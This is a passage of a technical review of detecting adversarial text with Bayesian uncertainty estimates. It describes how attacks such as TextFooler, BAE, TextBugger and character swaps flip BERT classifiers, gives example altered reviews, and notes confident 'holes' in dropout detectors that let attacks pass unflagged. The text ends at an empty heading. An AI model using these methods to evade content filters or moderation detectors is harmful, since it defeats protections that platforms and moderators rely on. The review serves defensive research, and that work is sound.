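# Detecting adversarial text with Bayesian uncertainty: entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

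## Adversarial text and the task of detecting it

An adversarial text is one that someone has altered so that a language classifier gets it wrong but a human reader still understands the original meaning. Spammers were misspelling words to get past email filters before researchers studied the practice. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) called this a long-standing real-world problem at a time when attacks on image classifiers rarely occurred outside research.

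Detectors try to catch such texts before anyone acts on the classifier's answer. One family of detectors, based on Bayesian statistics, runs the classifier many times with different plausible weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), then measures how uncertain the predictions are and how much they disagree. Researchers hope that altered texts produce more uncertainty or disagreement than ordinary ones.

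### From a sentence to class probabilities

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative for film reviews. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these through the layers of a neural network. The last layer produces one raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$. The softmax function then converts the raw scores into probabilities:

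$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. If a review gets a raw score of 2 for the positive class and 0 for the negative class, the terms are 7.39 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The model predicts the class with the highest probability.

The formula does not guarantee that predictions made at 0.88 are right 88% of the time, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing* that deep networks tend to be overconfident. The probabilities are also useful to attackers. Commercial classification services often return them with the prediction, so anyone with an account can edit a text, resubmit it and check whether the probability of the right class falls. An attack is black-box if the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, and white-box if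 the attacker also knows the model's weights.

### What counts as an adversarial text

Take a classifier $f$, an original text $x$ and an altered text $x^*$. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, call $x^*$ adversarial if

$$f(x^*) \neq f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad C_i(x, x^*) = 1 \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

Each $C_i$ is a yes-or-no constraint on the pair of texts, typically about grammar or similarity of meaning. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) also require that the classifier labelled $x$ correctly.

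This definition depends mostly on its constraints, which *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts into four kinds, illustrating each with a line of Shakespeare altered to violate it. Comparing thee to "a winter's day" changes the meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" is ungrammatical. Writing "5umm3r's" for "summer's", among other garbling, changes too many characters. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but would make a reader suspicious. An attack need not satisfy all four constraints. For example, an attacker who deliberately misspells words gives up correct spelling and relies on the reader to recognize the intended words.

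Pruthi and colleagues give a character-level example. A classifier rated the review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" as positive, but rated it negative when "beautiful" was misspelled as "beuatiful". *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives a word-level example, a complaint about film characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" and "totally estranged from reality". Changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully" reversed the predicted sentiment, though human readers would still take the sentence as a complaint.

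Images don't need such a list of constraints. The usual definition of an adversarial image is based on the smallest change that fools the classifier. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, write this as minimising the distance $\lVert x' - x \rVert$ between the altered input and the original. Pixel values are close to continuous, so an attacker can change thousands of them by amounts too small to see. But the smallest possible change to a sentence is one character, which a careful reader can see. Tokenization makes this worse, because one wrong letter can turn a familiar token into an unknown one.

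A small edit can greatly change a text's meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) point out in *BAE* that a language model asked to replace "good" in "the food was good" may suggest "bad", which fits the grammar but reverses the meaning. If a classifier then changes its prediction, it has made no mistake, so the altered text is not adversarial. Shaw, Ansari and Ekin overlook this in their 2025 review, *Adversarial Natural Language Processing*, when they illustrate word-level attacks by changing an "excellent" product to a "terrible" one.

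### The attacks and the datasets

Four attacks recur in the detection experiments. Each tries edits, queries the classifier and normally stops as soon as the predicted class changes.

TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, replaces words with synonyms. It first ranks the words by how far the probability of the right class drops when each one is removed. For each word, starting with the most important, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms and discards those that have a different part of speech or make the sentence too different from the original on an automatic measure of similarity. If any remaining candidates change the prediction, TextFooler picks the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most lowers the probability of the right class and goes on to the next word. TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, a pretrained language model that was then among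 the strongest classifiers, from 97.0% to 6.6% on restaurant reviews while altering about 14% of the words.

BAE, from Garg and Ramakrishnan, hides a word and uses BERT's language model to fill the gap, or inserts a new word next to it. Its replacements fit their context better than TextFooler's. For "Our server was great and we had perfect service", TextFooler produced "Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services", and BAE produced "Our server was decent and we had outstanding service".

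TextBugger (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) works mainly on characters. Its five edits turn "foolish" into "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" or "silly", and it picks whichever lowers the probability of the right class most. The attack that later papers call "Pruthi", after its first author, swaps, drops, adds or mistypes letters. It never changes the first or last letter of a word, because people read jumbled words easily when the ends stay in place. One such edit per sentence cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%. Pruthi and colleagues also found that models working on characters or word fragments were more vulnerable than models working on whole words. A whole-word model maps most misspellings to the same "unknown" token, whereas for the others every misspelling is a new input, which gives the attacker more options.

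Researchers usually run these attacks with *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library built from interchangeable parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a way of transforming text and a search method. The four most important datasets here are all public. Lengths in the table are approximate word counts.

| Dataset | Texts | Classes | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews | Positive, negative | 16 |
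| Yelp | Restaurant reviews | Positive, negative | 152 |
| AG News | News headlines with short descriptions | World, sports, business, science and technology | 43 |
| SNLI | Pairs of sentences based on image captions | Second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither | 8 |

SNLI differs from the other datasets because a substitution that wouldn't change a review's sentiment can change the correct answer. For example, "a kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is running.

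Researchers disagree about how well the attacks keep to their own constraints. Jin and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's film-review sentences were similar to the originals, and the answers averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, and the answers averaged 3.28 out of 5, below the 4 that they consider the minimum. They suspect that the wording of the earlier question raised its score, since two sentences that differ by a few words look similar even when they mean different things. That explanation seems right. When they tightened TextFooler's constraints to match human judgment, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The true label of some "adversarial" texts in detection experiments has therefore changed, which makes a detector's score on them harder to interpret.

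All four attacks date from 2018 to 2020 but are still in use. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) tests models with TextFooler, and *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a new detector against attacks that include TextFooler and BAE. Newer attacks use large language models to write the altered text. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) reports natural-looking examples that GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B misclassified.

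### Detecting an attack and resisting one

A robust classifier has to label an altered text correctly, whereas a detector only has to flag it as suspect. The best-known way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, which adds adversarial texts with their correct labels to the training data. It takes a lot of computation and can lower accuracy on clean texts, those not altered to fool the classifier. The early gains were modest. When Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on TextFooler's output, its accuracy under attack on film reviews rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Repairing the text before classifying it can work better. After a single swap of letters cut BERT's accuracy to 64.1%, Pruthi and colleagues raised it to 69.2% with adversarial training and to 88.3% with a model that corrected the spelling first. Spelling correction doesn't help, though, when an attack replaces a word with a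 correctly spelled synonym.

A detector can leave the classifier unchanged, but someone must decide what to do with the texts it flags. Yoo and colleagues suggest discarding them when the goal is to learn what a population thinks, as with consumer reviews, because the attacker's opinion is unwanted even if the classifier labels it correctly. They also mention processing flagged and unflagged texts separately. On a moderated website, the natural choice is to send flagged texts to a person. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes a system in which posts that pass the classifier go to the detector, and a human moderator reads whatever the detector flags. This system is meant to save moderators work, so it fails if the detector flags too many posts.

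### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Most detectors compute a detection score for each text and flag the text if the score exceeds a threshold. A common baseline uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the top class in a single ordinary prediction, and treats a low value as suspicious.

Two rates describe what a threshold does. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. Yin and colleagues and Yoo and colleagues fix the false positive rate at 10% and report the true positive rate there. (Yin and colleagues define the latter in words that fit a different quantity, the share of flagged texts that are really adversarial, but their figures only work out under the usual meaning.)

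A 10% false positive rate is high for practical use. Half the examples in Yin and colleagues' test sets are adversarial, a much larger share than on a real website. Suppose that 100 posts in 10,000 are adversarial and the detector catches 80 of them. With a 10% false positive rate, it also flags 990 clean posts, so only about one in 13 flagged posts is adversarial.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a detector works without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one. If adversarial inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and clean inputs score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the adversarial input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89,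 compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

A score with an AUROC well below 0.5 still separates adversarial from clean text, but in the wrong direction. At an AUROC of 0.2, the adversarial text has the lower score in 80% of adversarial-clean pairs, so reversing the score's sign would give an AUROC of 0.8. A defender can only do this after learning whether the attack in question raises or lowers the score. A defender who doesn't know this will accept the adversarial texts and flag the clean ones.

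### Two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier can be unsure of a text for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much training data there is. For example, a classifier trained on English film reviews may be unsure about "You have never seen anything like it" because the sentence could be praise or a warning. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right weights for an input, and more data of the relevant kind would reduce it. The same classifier would face this uncertainty with "Torque the flange bolts to forty newton-metres", because nothing in its training data resembles that sentence. Hu and colleagues list ambiguity, misspelled or unseen words, and inputs from outside the training distribution among the sources of uncertainty in language, and they warn that the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not sharp.

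A single softmax output cannot distinguish an ambiguous review from a sentence about bolts. Either could receive probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the sentence about bolts could just as easily receive 0.95 for one class. The difference should appear when several plausible sets of weights, sampled from the posterior, each make a prediction. For the ambiguous review, they should all give probabilities near 0.5. For the sentence about bolts, some may assign a high probability to the positive class and others an equally high probability to the negative class.

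## Drawing many predictions from one classifier

### Weights as a probability distribution

Ordinary training ends with a single set of weights. Bayesian statistics instead treats the weights, written $\omega$, as an unknown quantity with a probability distribution. The prior $p(\omega)$ describes which weights are plausible before training, and it is usually a bell curve around zero, which favours small weights. The likelihood $p(D \mid \omega)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\omega$ assigns to the correct labels in the training data $D$. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior:

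$$p(\omega \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \omega)\, p(\omega)}{p(D)}$$

Weights that are small and fit the training data well have a high posterior probability. With a bell-curve prior, ordinary training that penalises large weights finds a peak, or mode, of this distribution, as Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain. A Bayesian prediction averages over all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability:

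$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid D)\, d\omega \;\approx\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, \omega_t)$$

The sum on the right is a Monte Carlo estimate that averages the classifier's predictions across $T$ posterior samples. A detector mainly needs the $T$ separate predictions, because their spread indicates epistemic uncertainty.

The exact posterior can't be computed in practice because $p(D)$ is an integral over every possible setting of the weights. The smaller standard version of BERT has about 110 million weights, so trying only two values for each would take $2^{110{,}000{,}000}$ evaluations. Some sampling algorithms avoid computing $p(D)$. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, for example, moves through the space of weights so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really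 Like?* (2021) applied it to modern networks by spreading the work over hundreds of TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. This is useful for studying posteriors but requires far too much computation for a spam filter.

Practical detectors use cheaper approximations. In the table, $T$ is the number of predictions per text.

| Method | What differs between samples | Training needed | Cost of $T$ predictions | Variety |
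|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | Every weight, drawn around a learned mean | One run, with about twice the parameters | $T$ full passes | Low, near one mode |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are off | Ordinary training with dropout | $T$ full passes | Low, near one mode |
| Deep ensemble | Random start and order of training data | $T$ separate runs | $T$ full passes, $T$ stored models | High |
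| Stein variational gradient descent | Random start, plus a force pushing models apart | $T$ models trained together | $T$ full passes, $T$ stored models | High |
| Last layers only | Weights of the last few layers | Short fine-tuning | One pass through the shared layers, $T$ through the rest | Limited to the last layers |
| Low-rank adapters | Small matrices added to fixed weights | Fine-tuning of the small matrices | $T$ passes, one stored base model | Usually below a full ensemble |

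### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q_\theta(\omega)$ that is easy to sample, and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to bring the two close together. It measures closeness by the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior, which is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over samples from $q$ and equals zero only when the distributions match. Computing this directly would again require $p(D)$, so training maximises a different quantity:

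$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\!\left[\log p(D \mid \omega)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\!\left(q_\theta(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\right)$$

The first term rewards weights that fit the training labels, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. $\mathcal{L}$ equals $\log p(D)$ minus the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior. Since $p(D)$ does not depend on $\theta$, any increase in $\mathcal{L}$ reduces this divergence by the same amount.

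The usual choice is to give each weight its own bell curve, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Each sample of the weight is then $\mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is fresh random noise. Treating the weights as independent keeps this simple but ignores any relationship between them, and the results on transformers (the type of network BERT is) have been poor. In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026), a small transformer trained this way on SST-2 reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training.

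### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a guard against overfitting. During training it sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them, and it is normally switched off for prediction. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that training with dropout is also a form of variational inference. Switching off some inputs to layer $l$ has the same effect as setting columns of its weight matrix $M_l$ to zero:

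$$W_l = M_l \cdot \mathrm{diag}(z_l), \qquad z_{l,j} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_l)$$

Each $z_{l,j}$ is 1 with probability $p_l$ and 0 otherwise, so the dropout rate is $1 - p_l$. Each sample from $q$ is therefore a thinned version of one learned network. Gal and Ghahramani proved that the usual dropout training objective, with a penalty on large weights, approximately minimises the KL divergence from this $q$ to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that places probabilities on functions. Neither the network nor its training has to change. The passes can run in parallel, so $T$ predictions need not take longer than one, though they use more computation.

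Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2020), in *To BAN or Not to BAN*, used the method on BERT to find unreliable predictions in hate-speech detection. For adversarial text, Yin and colleagues used the following procedure with BERT:

1. Fine-tune BERT on the classification task as usual, or take a classifier that someone has already fine-tuned.
2. Turn dropout on for prediction, at a rate of 0.2 in every layer.
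3. Feed in the text, draw a fresh random mask for each layer and record the softmax probabilities.
4. Repeat step 3 with new masks until there are 10 sets of probabilities.
5. Compute a score from the spread of the 10 sets. Yin and colleagues use softmax variance, the variance of each class's probability averaged over classes.
6. Compare the score with the scores of clean texts.

They chose these settings by attacking 100 held-out texts per dataset and trying 10 to 100 passes and rates from 0.1 to 0.4. For RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, they chose 20 passes at a rate of 0.1. Tuning the detector therefore requires adversarial texts, even though it doesn't learn from them in the usual sense.

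Two details weaken the Bayesian interpretation of the BERT setting. Miok and colleagues report that BERT's standard training uses a dropout rate of 0.1 and warn that other rates might suit uncertainty estimation better. If Yin and colleagues' classifier was trained at that rate, predicting at 0.2 draws masks from a different distribution than the one used in training. The extra noise may help detection, but the theory that dropout approximates the posterior no longer applies. Yin and colleagues also found that averaging the variance over 10 copies of the text, each with about a tenth of the tokens masked, helped. This average mixes sensitivity to the input with disagreement about the weights. If each copy receives 10 passes, one text requires 100 passes.

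The averaging may help partly because 10 passes give a noisy estimate. If a class's probability follows a bell curve across masks, the variance estimated from 10 passes has a standard error of about 47% of the true variance, compared with 14% for 100 passes.

*UAT-LITE* (2026) tests 10-pass dropout on BERT with three datasets, including SST-2. The averaged probabilities matched the model's actual accuracy better than those from a single pass, but not as well as those from temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant. Temperature scaling can't replace dropout in a detector, however, because it still yields only one prediction per text.

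### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different random starts, with the training examples in a different order each time. Treating the resulting models as posterior samples is a looser approximation than variational inference, since no step fits them to the posterior as a whole. Their advantage is that they make varied predictions. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) compared networks by their predictions as well as their weights. Networks from different random starts reached different modes and made different predictions. Samples from dropout, or from a bell curve fitted around one solution, could make similar predictions even when their weights were far apart.

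This variety is hard to get from BERT. Miok and colleagues report that pretraining a single BERT model takes more than a month on four TPUs, so researchers usually start every ensemble member from the same pretrained weights. In *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) and *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025), the members of a "deep ensemble" also share one fine-tuned BERT, with three separate classifiers trained on top of it. Such ensembles may be less useful, because models that share a basin, a connected region of low training loss, can lack the diversity an ensemble needs (*How Good is a Single Basin?*, 2024). Results for ensembles of BERT may therefore understate how well fully independent models could perform.

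Even a limited ensemble can beat dropout. On SST-2, *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads* reports that dropout came close to the three-classifier ensemble in accuracy but was worse at recognising texts unlike the training data. The paper's own method builds an ensemble from pruned attention heads, the parts of a transformer that relate tokens to one another, and keeps six heads per block. At 16-bit precision, this ensemble took no longer than a single model.

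### Confident nonsense

Smith and Gal showed the effects of low variety in an experiment on images of handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to two numbers and rebuilds an image from them, so that every point on a plane corresponded to an image. They gave the image at each point to a classifier with Monte Carlo dropout and mapped how much its predictions disagreed.

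The map looked sensible near the training data. Farther away it had holes, regions where the rebuilt images were meaningless shapes but the classifier's predictions were confident and agreed with one another. For example, the classifier labeled one shapeless scribble a 2 with high confidence. An attacker who finds such a region can fool the classifier without raising the uncertainty score.

Smith and Gal attribute the holes to dropout's tendency to capture the posterior around only one of its modes. Thinned versions of one network may be too simple a family to represent the others, and the KL divergence that variational inference minimises also favours a narrow fit. Suppose the posterior has two equal, well-separated modes. A $q$ that matches one exactly and leaves out the other has a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.69, however far apart they are. A single broad bell curve over both would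 put much of its probability in the gap, where the posterior is almost zero, so its divergence would grow without limit as the modes moved apart. The thesis *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) similarly describes dropout as a coarse approximation that often underestimates epistemic uncertainty and depends on the dropout rate and the network's design.

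Smith and Gal tried training a few dropout networks from different random starts and pooling their predictions. Even a small ensemble filled some of the holes. Smith and Gal don't guarantee that it captures the true posterior, because it weights every network equally. The pooled samples would be accurate only if the posterior had many modes of roughly equal probability and training reached each about equally often. The evidence that the ensemble helps is a visual comparison of two maps of digit images, which would be hard to repeat for text because sentences are much harder to lay out on a plane.

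### Pushing the samples apart

Deep ensembles rely on chance to produce different models. Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) trains $n$ models together and adds a force that drives them apart. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Learned Models Can Detect Adversarial Malware For Free*, update the weights of model $i$ by

$$\omega_i \leftarrow \omega_i - \frac{\epsilon}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[k(\omega_j,\omega_i)\,\nabla_{\omega_j}\ell(\omega_j) - \gamma\,\nabla_{\omega_j}k(\omega_j,\omega_i)\Big]$$

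Here $\ell$ is the training loss, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $k(\omega_j,\omega_i) = \exp(-\lVert\omega_j-\omega_i\rVert^2/2h^2)$ measures how similar two models' weights are, where $h$ is the median distance between models. The first term lowers the loss using the gradients of model $i$ and of models similar to it. The second term pushes model $i$ away from its neighbours, with a strength set by $\gamma$. With only one model, the second term vanishes and the rule becomes ordinary gradient descent.

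Doan, Nguyen and colleagues compared SVGD with dropout, variational inference and a deep ensemble on Android malware, taking 10 samples from each. With no attack, an ordinary network separated malware from harmless apps with an AUROC of 0.964, and the four alternatives ranged from 0.952 to 0.969, so sampling reduced accuracy little, if at all. Of the four, SVGD was best at detecting adversarial malware. However, SVGD's repulsion acts on weights, and two networks with very different weights can still make the same predictions.

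### Making only the last layers Bayesian

Predictions can share most of a network's computation if only its last layers vary. Smith and Gal did this in a second experiment, on photographs of cats and dogs, by applying dropout only to the layers they had retrained. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *LiBRe*, built a complete detector on the idea, also for images.

One method starts with a pretrained image classifier, ResNet-50, and makes 20 copies of its last block of layers. During six further rounds of training, each image passes through one randomly chosen copy, so the copies learn from different examples and their weights diverge. At prediction time, an image passes once through the shared layers, and all 20 copies then process the result in parallel. Prediction was only slightly slower than with the original network.

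Deng and colleagues also trained the copies to disagree about altered images. They added uniform random noise to the training images and rewarded the network for a large value of

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \min\!\left(\lVert \tilde z_i^{(a)} - \tilde z_i^{(b)} \rVert^2,\; \gamma\right)$$

where $B$ is a batch of images and $\tilde z_i^{(a)}$ and $\tilde z_i^{(b)}$ are the outputs of two randomly chosen copies for noisy image $i$. These outputs are internal features, which the network has yet to turn into class probabilities. The cap $\gamma$, here 0.5, stops the reward from growing once the copies disagree more than they usually do on clean images. The detection score is the variance of the features across the 20 copies.

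On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, LiBRe's AUROC was at least 0.983 against each of 10 attacks, while dropout's fell as low as 0.577. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, from 76.13% for the original network to 76.19% with LiBRe.

Much of this success seems to come from training on noisy images. Deng and colleagues also tested ordinary variational inference on the last layers, and its AUROC against a simple one-step attack was 0.029. Adding the same reward for disagreement raised it to 0.990. They acknowledge that the reward moves the samples slightly away from the true posterior. The score also mattered. When they replaced feature variance with softmax variance, LiBRe's AUROC dropped to 0.708 against the one-step attack and 0.107 against a stronger one, so we can infer little from the headline results about scores computed from class probabilities.

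LiBRe would be hard to transfer to text. Pixel attacks change each pixel by a limited amount, so uniform noise of a similar size covers the same range of changes. Synonym swaps have no such range, so although a defender could train on random word edits or add noise to token embeddings, neither is guaranteed to cover the changes an attacker makes.

### Sampling small changes to a pretrained model

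Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large model by training a small number of parameters. It leaves the pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction $BA$, the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a typical size in BERT, full fine-tuning adjusts 589,824 parameters. A correction of rank 4, in which $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, has only 6,144.

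Bella, a method from Doan, Shamsi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Learning (Bella)*, turns these corrections into posterior samples. Sample $i$ is

$$W_i = W_0 + B_i A_i$$

and the samples can be trained separately, as an ensemble, or together with SVGD. The table gives the costs for the image encoder of CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and captions.

| | Samples | Trainable parameters | Memory | Storage |
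|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1 | 113 million | 5.05 GB | 433 MB |
| Full SVGD | 5 | 567 million | 8.35 GB | 2,222 MB |
| Bella with SVGD | 5 | 1.84 million | 4.50 GB | 439 MB |
| Bella with SVGD | 100 | 36.9 million | 5.19 GB | 572 MB |

With five samples, Bella matched full SVGD's 97.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, an easy image dataset. On ImageNet it reached 78.2%, compared with 76.9% for the single model and 79.4% for full SVGD. Bella's samples also disagreed more on misclassified images than on correctly classified ones, and the difference was about as clear as with full SVGD.

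The savings reduce the variety among the models. Full ensembles and full SVGD kept slightly more of their accuracy under attack than Bella did, which Doan, Shamsi and colleagues attribute to the greater diversity of models whose weights can all change. They suggest that missing some modes may not matter, because many modes could be the same network with its units in a different order. But reordering can't explain all the modes, since it leaves predictions unchanged, and *Deep Ensembles* found that networks from different random starts predict differently.

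### Cheaper sampling for transformers in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on language models has mostly tried to further reduce the computation needed to sample adapters. *BaRA* (2026) notes that, among earlier methods, ensembles of adapters need several training runs, and the Laplace method uses the curvature of the loss to fit a bell curve around a finished adapter. BLoB (2024) learns the mean and spread of the adapter's weights in a single fine-tuning run. Training-Free Bayesianization avoids that run by searching for a suitable amount of random noise to add to an existing adapter.

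Other methods make less of the model random. ScalaBL, as described in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), samples in a space with only as many dimensions as the adapter's rank. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) keeps the adapter's matrices fixed and learns a distribution over a mask that acts on its ranks, which adds almost no computation. *BaLoRA* (2026) makes the noise depend on the input by giving larger perturbations to larger internal activations. This could help a detector if altered texts produced unusual activations, but the noise could also track some harmless property of the text.

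Toure and Stephens apply the low-rank idea without a pretrained model. They write every weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and use variational inference on these factors, so the weights vary together instead of independently. They tested a four-layer transformer on SST-2, then measured how well the disagreement between samples distinguished news items from film reviews.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, news against reviews | Parameters | Training time |
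|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank variational | 80.6% | 0.640 | 1.5 million | 8.2 minutes |
| Full variational | 75.2% | 0.622 | 19.8 million | 23.1 minutes |
| Deep ensemble of five | 82.5% | 0.657 | 49.6 million | 64.7 minutes |

The low-rank model came close to the ensemble with a thirty-third of the parameters and about an eighth of the training time. In a further test, pooling five low-rank models, which is similar to Smith and Gal's remedy, improved the separation. But none of the AUROCs in the table is high, even though news items differ from film reviews far more obviously than a review differs from a copy with two synonyms swapped.

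## What entropy, mutual information and KL divergence each measure

A detector needs one score per text, but $T$ posterior samples give it $T$ lists of class probabilities. Suppose four samples of a film-review classifier assign probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.15 to the positive class. Their average is 0.55, but none of the four is near 0.5.

In the formulas below, $p_t$ is the list of class probabilities from sample $t$, $p_{t,k}$ is the probability of class $k$ in that list, $K$ is the number of classes and $\bar p$ is the average of the $T$ lists.

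### Entropy, KL divergence and the seven scores

Entropy measures how uncertain a single list of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

The surprise of seeing class $k$ is $-\log p_k$, which is large when the class was improbable. Entropy is the average surprise. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the maximum is 0.693 for the two classes of SST-2 or Yelp, 1.099 for the three of SNLI and 1.386 for the four of AG News.

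KL divergence, the measure of closeness in variational inference, can also compare two lists of class probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ is the average extra surprise for someone who expects $q$ when the labels follow $p$. It is never negative, and it depends on the order of the two distributions. With two classes, if $p$ gives the first class a probability of 0.9 and $q$ gives it 0.5, the divergence is 0.368 nats. Swapping $p$ and $q$ raises it to 0.511, because an observer who expects 0.9 gives only 0.1 to a class that occurs half the time.

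The table defines seven scores built from these quantities. In the middle column, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the whole posterior and $p_\omega$ is the prediction with weights $\omega$. The right column gives the estimate a detector computes.

| Score | Over the whole posterior | From $T$ samples |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | $H(\mathbb{E}[p_\omega])$ | $H(\bar p)$ |
| Expected entropy | $\mathbb{E}[H(p_\omega)]$ | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ |
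| Mutual information | $H(\mathbb{E}[p_\omega]) - \mathbb{E}[H(p_\omega)]$ | $H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ |
| Reverse mutual information | $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(\mathbb{E}[p_\omega] \parallel p_{\omega})]$ | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(\bar p \parallel p_t)$ |
| Expected pairwise KL | $\mathbb{E}_{\omega,\omega'}[\mathrm{KL}(p_\omega \parallel p_{\omega'})]$ | $\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_s\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(p_s \parallel p_t)$ |
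| Softmax variance | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(p_{\omega,k})$ | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (p_{t,k} - \bar p_k)^2$ |
| Variation ratio | $1 - \max_k P(\arg\max_j p_{\omega,j} = k)$ | $1 - \frac{1}{T}\max_k \#\{t : \arg\max_j p_{t,j} = k\}$ |

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged predictions, which is 0.688 for the four samples above. Expected entropy is the average of the samples' individual entropies, which are 0.199, 0.325, 0.500 and 0.423, giving 0.362. Both are high when the individual samples are uncertain, but only predictive entropy is also high when confident samples disagree. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, here 0.326, so it measures only the disagreement. The variation ratio is the share of samples whose top class differs from the most common one. It is 0.5 here because the samples split two against two.

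### Mutual information as distance from the average

Smith and Gal describe mutual information as the amount we would learn about a detector's weights from the true label of the text. To illustrate this with a finite number of samples, suppose we pick one of the four at random, draw a label according to its probabilities and see only the label. Mutual information is how much we learn from the label, on average, about which sample was picked. The label "positive" is strong evidence that it was one of the first two. If all four had predicted 0.5, we would learn nothing from the label, even though the prediction would be very uncertain.

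Mutual information is also a KL divergence. Take the average divergence from each sample to the mean prediction and split the logarithm:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(p_t \parallel \bar p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t\sum_k p_{t,k}\log p_{t,k} \;-\; \sum_k \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{t,k}\Big)\log \bar p_k$$

The first term on the right is the negative of the expected entropy. The bracket in the second term is $\bar p_k$, so that term, including its minus sign, is $H(\bar p)$. The sum is therefore predictive entropy minus expected entropy, which is mutual information by definition. In the example, the four divergences are 0.409, 0.293, 0.258 and 0.346, and their average is 0.326, as before.

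### Reverse and pairwise divergence

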